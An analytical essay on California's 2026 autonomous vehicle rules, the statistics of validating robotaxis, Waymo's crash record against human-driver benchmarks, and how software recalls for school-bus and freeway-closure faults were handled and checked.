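California issued its first permits for testing with a driver in 2014. A company needed trained drivers and $5 million of insurance, and paid $150 to register 10 vehicles and 20 drivers (Autoblog, 2014). In 2018, the state added permits for driverless testing and for public use, but excluded trucks. The rules relied heavily on the manufacturer's word, since it had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe (PropertyCasualty360, *California DMV approves driverless testing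 and public use rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2018).

On April 28, 2026, California adopted a much stricter version of its autonomous vehicle rules and opened it to heavy trucks. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. It needs a safety case and a minimum number of test miles at each stage. The deployment rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also set a minimum number of test miles for expanding an existing permit.

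| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Miles without a driver | Miles to widen a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other cars | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

In each of the first two stages, a truck company may drive up to 400,000 miles in other states. At least 200,000 of the million miles across both stages must therefore be in California. The out-of-state roads must be the same as the intended Californian ones or comparable in features such as road type, speed, climate and signs.

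The manufacturer must declare the conditions its cars can't handle, such as snow, fog or construction zones, and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain. If there is a problem, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather its cars drive in, so it can reverse one step of the release without revoking the whole permit. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

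The new rules no longer require companies to report disengagements. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report system failures (malfunctions that prevent the software from driving reliably), hard braking and other events. This removes a misleading number, but some errors may now go unreported. If working software confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one and the test driver steers away, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV would do well to ask for those cases too.

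### What a mileage threshold can prove

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department based the 50,000-mile threshold on test data from companies that already had driverless permits. The 500,000-mile threshold for trucks came from the mileage of truck fleets in other states, and it also suits trucks' longer routes and higher speeds. The department did not derive either threshold from a tolerable failure rate. It wrote that meeting the thresholds shows "sufficient experience to apply" and that it "will not solely rely" on them.

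That is a sensible use of such numbers, because they can't show that a vehicle is safe. A car with 100 times the death rate of human drivers would have about a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone. A truck with the same death rate would have a 58% chance of driving 500,000 miles without a death. Even a car with ten times as many reported crashes per mile as human drivers would have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. The rules also don't require a vehicle to cover the specified distance without crashing, so the DMV has to judge any crashes that occur.

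The thresholds are more useful for finding common faults. The hypothetical car that meets a stopped school bus once per 1,000 miles and wrongly passes one in ten would make about five illegal passes in 50,000 miles. The DMV could learn of them only if someone looked for them, because an illegal pass may not involve a crash, hard braking or a malfunction.

The 25,000 miles needed to widen a permit are weaker evidence. Suppose a company wants to add freeways, where its cars meet a closed lane once per 500 miles and wrongly enter one closure in 100. In 25,000 freeway miles, the cars would meet 50 closures and have a 61% chance of handling all of them correctly. A fleet driving 400,000 freeway miles a week would then wrongly enter eight closures a week. To show with 95% confidence that they wrongly enter fewer than 1% of closures, the cars would have to handle about 300 without a mistake, which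 takes 150,000 miles. It would therefore be better to set the threshold by the number of encounters than by miles. This would also stop a company from collecting most of its required miles at quiet times on easy stretches of road.

### Why the rollout took so long

If rare failures are hard to find, fix and rule out, cars that already drive well should still need years of work before they can drive without supervision. Waymo's freeway service fits this explanation. Google had a freeway system good enough to lend to employees in 2012, but Waymo did not open freeway rides until 13 years later, even though airport trips would have given it a commercial reason to open them sooner. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told reporters that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another Waymo engineer pointed to the greater severity of crashes at freeway speeds, and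 to construction, police activity, animals and crashed vehicles.

Some companies blamed validation for their delays. When Cruise postponed its San Francisco service in July 2019, it said it needed many more test miles to validate the car's safety. Aurora moved the launch of its driverless trucks in Texas from the end of 2024 to April 2025 to finish validating them. These statements deserve some caution, because investors would rather hear that a company needs more validation than that its software isn't good enough.

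Regulation is the clearest cause of delay for self-driving trucks in California. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the state effectively barred them while they advanced in Texas. Earl Adams Jr., a former federal truck-safety official who now works for the autonomous-truck company PlusAI, told FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* that the state wanted to understand what it was regulating, "and so it just took time". Labour groups also supported restrictions. Mishra's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that in 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks. Under the ban, California lost ground to Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

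But regulation can't explain most of the delay elsewhere. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017, eight years before Aurora's launch, and PlusAI itself doesn't plan to begin commercial driverless service until 2027. Companies have had a legal way to run robotaxis in California since 2018. The California DMV cleared Waymo for nearly all of Southern California in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). San Diego riders waited until September 2026, although Waymo also needed the Public Utilities Commission's approval during that time.

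The cost of vehicles and the work of mapping each city limited how fast a working service could spread. In the early years, a single lidar could cost $75,000, more than most cars. But a few hundred expensive cars are enough for a first driverless service, and Waymo mapped enough of ten more metropolitan areas to triple its total within a year. Tesla uses cheaper sensors and says it doesn't depend on detailed maps made in advance, yet it still missed Musk's 2020 forecast by five years. Cheaper sensors may have made the driving problem harder for Tesla, so cost may still explain part of the delay.

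Whether a company survived the delay depended on its funding. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, had $372 million of revenue and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that this is a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Ford and General Motors stopped funding similar work. But the lack of money was partly a result of the delay, since a driverless taxi that worked at scale in 2019 would have attracted investors more easily.

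Public opposition grew mainly after the cars reached the streets, and much of it was a response to failures. San Francisco's officials, for example, became hostile as robotaxis blocked emergency vehicles and traffic. Opposition could slow expansion, but it doesn't explain why the cars needed safety drivers for most of the 2010s.

The slow rollout is therefore good evidence that rare situations are hard to handle, and weaker evidence about how hard they are to validate. Companies spent much of the 2010s improving the software and deciding when to trust it, not proving a death rate. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public more than two years before its millionth driverless mile, and it didn't reach the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation until 2026. An outsider can't tell from these dates how long the improving and the deciding each took.

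### The price of going faster or slower

RAND modelled the harm from waiting over decades, and Waymo's own crash rates allow a rough estimate for a single year's delay. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would be in about 139 injury crashes a year. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so this estimate assumes that only half of the fleet's 208 million miles a year replace human driving. Human drivers would have about 392 injury crashes over those 104 million miles, so delaying the fleet by a year would cause about 253 extra injury crashes. Assuming that the empty miles also replace human driving would more than double that estimate. The result also depends on Waymo's human benchmark being fair, and on its passengers otherwise travelling by car.

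A faster rollout exposes more people to undiscovered faults, but it also reveals those faults sooner. Suppose one fault injures someone every 2 million miles on average, and engineers need four weeks after the first injury to fix it. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take half a week on average to reveal the fault, then injure eight more people on average before the fix. A fleet a tenth the size would take five weeks to reveal it, but would injure only 0.8 more people on average before the fix.

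A bad crash could also bring the backlash that Kalra warned of. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, thinks Waymo is gambling on becoming ubiquitous before a tragedy turns the public against robotaxis. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that the cars should meet a higher standard and that companies must introduce them properly before they become widespread.

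The company can add cars quickly where it has a long, good record and keep the fleet small where conditions are new. Under the rule for widening a release, Waymo's mileage could justify rapid growth on familiar surface streets, but its freeway service should have grown only as fast as its freeway record.

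## Comparing the record with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, enough to compare their crashes directly with those of human drivers. The calculation needs only the number of crashes and miles for each group, but it is hard to make both crash counts cover the same kind of event on the same kind of road.

### How to build a fair comparison

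Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about even the slightest damage their driverless cars caused or suffered. NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report well over half of the crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure someone. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

One remedy is to compare only crashes serious enough for both sides to record. Waymo uses three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. It also raises the human injury count to allow for unreported crashes:

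estimated human injury crashes = police-reported injury crashes ÷ (1 − 0.32)

If police recorded 68 injury crashes, the estimated total is 100. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Minor crashes are much harder to compare. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, called their own comparison inconclusive because they had no matching figure for human drivers. Waymo dropped the comparison after NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. A company must now report a two-vehicle crash with damage below $1,000 only if its car hit the other vehicle (Waymo, 2025), and no human crash data follow that rule.

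The two rates also need the same unit. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles too. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles.

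The roads have to match as well. Waymo takes its human figures from passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, then adjusts them for where its cars drive within each county:

human benchmark = sum, over all areas, of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there)

Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight downtown (invented numbers). If they do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, their average is 3.2. A fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 6.8.

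Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. If another driver hits a Waymo car waiting at a red light, the crash still counts, because the human figures also include drivers who weren't at fault. The worst injury to anyone in the crash determines its severity, even if the Waymo is empty. Neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones count crashes that a car helps to cause without being part of the collision.

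### What three serious crashes can support

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 55, or 94.82%. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482) and that Waymo had three. The rates for individual cities imply that one of the three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco, with none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

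If crashes are independent, three observed crashes are compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing those limits by 58, the number of crashes expected of human drivers, gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes. Three crashes are therefore enough to show a large reduction, but not its exact size. A fleet with 85% fewer serious crashes would injure about 15 times as many people as one with 99% fewer.

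A fourth serious crash would also have lowered the reduction through June from 95% to 93%. Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes through March, a 94% reduction, which also implies three such crashes. The reduction rose to 95% by June because the cars drove another three months without a fourth.

The next update to the record may include a serious-injury crash. A crash in Los Angeles in July left a woman in critical condition, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo says another car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. The crash would count against Waymo if the police report records a serious injury, even though the other driver apparently caused it.

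That reliance on police reports is a small weakness. If Waymo can't obtain the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" instead of serious. Because the count is only three, an assessor should ask how many crashes are marked "unknown".

The figures for single cities are weaker evidence still. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of recording no serious crashes.

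### Where the cars do less well

Injury crashes are common enough to compare by type.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
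| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier impact | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag is also smaller, at 41%.

One likely reason is that a car has more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether the vehicle behind hits it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurers' institute IIHS, counted the two kinds of crash separately over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The cars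 don't seem to get hit from behind more often than human drivers do. Some of those 13 crashes may still have followed braking that a human would have avoided, but the counts don't show how many.

The comparison does not cover freeways, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to test for a difference. It also leaves out near misses and traffic violations that caused no crash.

Even when a crash is counted, the count gives an assessor little information about how well the car drove. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the car's speed at 17 mph before it braked and describes her injuries as minor. The crash adds one to the count of pedestrian injuries, but the count doesn't show whether a careful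 driver would have approached a line of cars outside a school more slowly. That question is for the investigators, who haven't yet determined the cause.

### The fatal crashes

By late August 2026, three fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars with no one in the driver's seat, according to Westword, and Waymo's cars were not considered at fault.

- San Francisco, January 2025: a speeding vehicle slammed into a line of cars at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo. Shaban reports that a passenger in another car and a dog died, and that this was the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. NBC Bay Area reports seven people injured.
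- Tempe, September 2025: by Waymo's account, an empty car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle ran over the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).
- Dallas, August 2026: another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, which had slowed down, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

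The first two crashes are presumably among the three serious ones in Waymo's figures. If so, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in at least two of the three.

Other people started all three of the fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, but many human drivers in fatal crashes are blameless too. An analyst who excludes such crashes for Waymo, which would bring its rate to zero, has to exclude them for human drivers as well. Counting every fatal crash on both sides gives a rough comparison. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the US death rate per mile, partly because it counts every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars had been in two by the end of June.

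A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't yet prove a reduction in deaths, and Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a reduction. The zero-failure test can't be used here because it requires a record without deaths.

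Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results have the usual limits of simulation, but they and the fall in serious injuries make a reduction in deaths more plausible.

### Checks by others

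Teoh and colleagues started from the same federal crash reports as Waymo, but they accounted for unreported crashes by removing the driverless crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, rather than by raising the human count. They merged 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents, then excluded any that happened on private property, had a human driving or weren't really crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They kept 22% of the crashes, including all the doubtful cases, and 64 of the crashes they kept involved driverless Waymos.

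Judging which crashes were reportable is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. The researchers checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had rejected. That suggests they sorted the crashes sensibly and, if anything, counted too many against the driverless cars.

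None of this study's three authors was a Waymo employee. The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage, and two of the authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with co-authors who included Waymo staff.

The reinsurer Swiss Re counted liability claims, in which somebody demands payment for damage or injury, instead of using police reports. Jang reports that the study found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles. Claims reflect fault better than crash counts do, since people seldom claim against a driver who did nothing wrong. But Swiss Re did the study jointly with Waymo, and four of the six authors were Waymo employees.

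Most of the peer-reviewed research also comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Journal reviewers check the method and reasoning, but they don't usually audit the company's records.

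| Study and outcome | Miles | Waymo's count | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: any crash worth reporting | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
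| Swiss Re: property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 9 | 75 | 88% (77–95%) |
| Swiss Re: injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | 25 | 92% (71–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo and Swiss Re are calculated from the counts and treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. All the studies also cover some of the same miles. Their agreement is useful mainly because each study handles unreported crashes differently, and those differences haven't changed the overall result.

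Jang also calculated how much weight an insurer setting a price in one city should give to that city's own crash record, with the rest going to data from elsewhere. The weights ranged from 12% to 46%, so a record that is convincing across several cities can leave a lot of doubt about any one of them.

### Criticisms of the benchmark

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27, or 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to differences in the area covered, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and the surrounding area, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues also suspect an error in some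 of the official mileage data.

Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 64% below the corrected figure of 1.87. Waymo's choice of benchmark is defensible, since a crash rate for suburban roads is a poor guide to a dense city centre. But an assessor should ask for the result under several reasonable benchmarks. In this case, Waymo has fewer injury crashes under all of them, but the size of the reduction varies.

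The correction for unreported crashes matters less. It is a national estimate, though reporting habits vary from place to place. Without it, Waymo's human benchmark for all cities would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to that benchmark would fall from 82% to 74%.

Teoh and colleagues also raise the objection behind Britain's stricter standard, that the average human driver is a low bar. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover. The difference can still be roughly estimated. In the invented example used earlier for Britain's standard, sober and attentive drivers had a death rate 37% below average. If the same held for injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 72% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average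 driver's. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if their injury crash rate were less than a fifth of the average.

Newer cars are also safer than older ones, regardless of who drives them. Swiss Re therefore made a second comparison, using only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reduction in injury claims was 90%, slightly less than the 92% in the first comparison.

About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside to injure, which lowers the number of injury crashes without any improvement in the driving. This probably explains only a small part of the difference from human drivers, because the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in it.

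Even with a low crash rate per mile, a self-driving service could increase total crashes if it added enough driving. Waymo argues that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase, but the amount of human driving it replaces is a more useful measure. At Waymo's rates, its cars have as many injury crashes in 100 miles as human drivers have in 18, so the service reduces injury crashes only if every 100 miles its cars drive, including miles without passengers, replace more than 18 miles of human driving. That seems likely for a taxi service, though less so for riders who would otherwise have taken a train.

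Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, mentions two further complaints: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and too much of the evidence comes from the company or its partners. The first limits where the result applies. Waymo's adjustment also does not account for the time of day, and neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much snow. The second complaint is fair, although Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so others can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that the consistent results across cities support the conclusions.

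### Why Tesla's figures are harder to use

For years, Tesla has published how far its cars travel between crashes with its supervised driver assistance on. The distance is usually several million miles, which the company compares with a US average of well under a million. Tesla counts a crash even if the system switched off up to five seconds before impact, which prevents one distortion, but the comparison fails for other reasons.

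Tesla mainly counts crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national average includes many milder ones. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car, and drivers have tended to use the system on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, and the system doesn't change either rate. If they do 30% of their driving on freeways, they average 3.1 crashes per million miles. If 90% of the miles driven with the system on are freeway miles, the average for those miles is 1.3. Comparing the two averages would make the system appear to prevent 58% of crashes, even though it has no effect.

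Tesla could produce a better figure by comparing the same model of car on the same roads with the system on and off, and allowing for drivers switching it off when the driving gets difficult. That figure would still measure the driver and the software together, so it couldn't be compared with Waymo's.

The usual comparison, by contrast, makes Tesla's robotaxis look worse than they are. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles in Austin between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles. The article compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But the Tesla count includes crashes that a person might never have reported. The human figure also seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. By Waymo's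 national figures, a US driver is in a police-reported crash about once per 300,000 miles.

Teoh and colleagues' method would give a different result. If only 22% of the nine crashes were worth reporting, Tesla had about two, or four per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06 on city streets. But NHTSA had already stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes by then, so the true share is probably higher. If all nine were worth reporting, the rate would be 18 per million miles, more than four times the human rate. Tesla has blacked out most of the details that would show how many were worth reporting, and nine crashes are too few for a precise rate anyway.

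The employees aboard may also have prevented some crashes, so even a rate equal to that of human drivers would not justify removing them.

Outsiders can compare Waymo fairly with human drivers mainly because the company chooses to publish its driverless mileage, while its competitors publish little or none. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their miles by month and location, separating supervised from driverless miles, and that NHTSA grade injuries on the scale police already use. They needed three people to read hundreds of crash descriptions, and their results appeared 19 months after the last crash they covered, which is much too late for a regulator deciding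 whether to let a fleet grow this month.

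## Finding new failures after release and checking the fix

Crash comparisons are too slow to catch a fault that began last week, and they miss faults that haven't yet caused a crash. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over faults in its driving software, and only one followed a reported collision with another vehicle. A company needs another way to find such faults early and to check whether its repair has worked.

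### From the first event to a tested repair

The work has six steps:

1. Detect the event, from the car's own records or from reports by police, schools, passengers and other drivers.
2. Find the cause.
3. Restrict operation, so that the cars stay out of the situation they can't handle.
4. Repair the software.
5. Test the repair.
6. Watch for recurrence once the cars are back in that situation.

The cars should be restricted even before engineers know the cause of a failure. Finding the cause may take weeks, and unrestricted cars would keep meeting the same situation in the meantime.

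To test a repair, engineers can reconstruct the event in a simulator and run the old software first. If the old software doesn't fail, the reconstruction has left out whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software is little evidence that the repair works. They then vary the speeds, distances and timing. They also rerun earlier tests to check for a regression, a failure in something the software used to do correctly.

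### How a software recall works

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve a new system before it goes on the road, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A manufacturer that later finds a safety defect must file a report with the agency describing the defect and its danger, the number of vehicles affected, how the company learned of the problem, and the remedy. Because Waymo's cars share their software, the company estimates in its reports that 100% of the listed vehicles have the defect.

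NHTSA publishes the report and checks it for gaps. When Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads but had no permanent repair, NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report.

When an ordinary car is recalled, its owner gets a letter and may have to visit a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so it sends no letters, and the cars can keep carrying passengers. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, the company has said a software recall is a notice that it intends to fix a problem and doesn't mean vehicles come off the road.

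The date of a recall therefore says little about when the danger began or ended.

| Recall | What the cars did | First event listed | Filed | Cars | State of the repair at filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Drove on past stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Update complete for three weeks |
| 26E026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions only |
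| 26E035 | Entered freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted; update four days away |
| 26E086 | Entered closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended; no update |
| 26E087 | Moved off against a police hand signal | May 8, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Update complete for two weeks |

If NHTSA later doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query, an investigation of the repair itself.

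### The update that sent cars past school buses

Waymo's release of August 20, 2025, changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes indicated that a car stopped or stopping for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

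Each part was reasonable on its own, so testing the parts separately could easily have missed the fault. A test of the whole car could also have missed it if the test ended when the car stopped, because the fault was that the car started moving again.

Waymo put the release on most of its fleet in mid-September. Its own monitoring found the first known event, on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. That month an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt.

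Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, and they traced the fault in October. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The last car received it on November 17, eight weeks after the first known event. The filing mentions no restriction on driving near school buses during those weeks. It lists 12 citations and no collisions. On December 2, Waymo decided to conduct a recall, after its safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

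The August release can't explain every case. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, starting about three months before the release. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district alone had counted 20 citations by December 1. Waymo attributed only 12 to this fault across all its cities. The repair also included other improvements around school buses that the filing doesn't specify, so Waymo may have known of more than one problem.

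### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed, saying in a letter cited by The Robot Report that five of its first 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured it of a fix.

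Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took 12 days. But the rollout was over by January 12, 2026, when a Waymo in Austin passed a bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. NHTSA said "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

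NHTSA's statement compares incident counts from before and after the repair, but the fleet drove much farther in the second period. At 2 million miles a week, it drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and roughly ten times as far in the following year. If there were twice as many incidents after the repair as before, the rate per mile would still have fallen by about 80%, so the repair could have helped a great deal even though the cars still passed buses.

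Waymo's statement is also encouraging but incomplete. The 12 citations in its filing came within about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November would have brought about 34 more, even if the fleet hadn't grown. Chance can't plausibly explain why there were none. But a car is cited only if a camera or police officer records it and somebody pursues the case, so citations can also fall because people stop looking. An assessor should ask the school districts whether they were still checking their bus video.

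If citations continued until March, the November update didn't end the problem, and some later change probably did. NHTSA is examining a remedy that newer software has since replaced. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo wants further discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing. That is a fair request, but such a system would need to record which version each car was running when it failed, because otherwise nobody can tell which change worked.

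### Two freeway repairs and a ban

The freeway failures began in Phoenix. An amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one event on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

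On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger who rode through a construction zone that month said that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, and that police chased it.

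Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on June 8. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and finished on June 29.

Accounts differ on when the cars returned to freeways. According to the filing, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on July 29. Most likely, Waymo first sent cars onto freeways without paying passengers and opened the service to the public about a month later. The filing is the better source for when the repaired software began driving in real freeway traffic, because it comes from Waymo.

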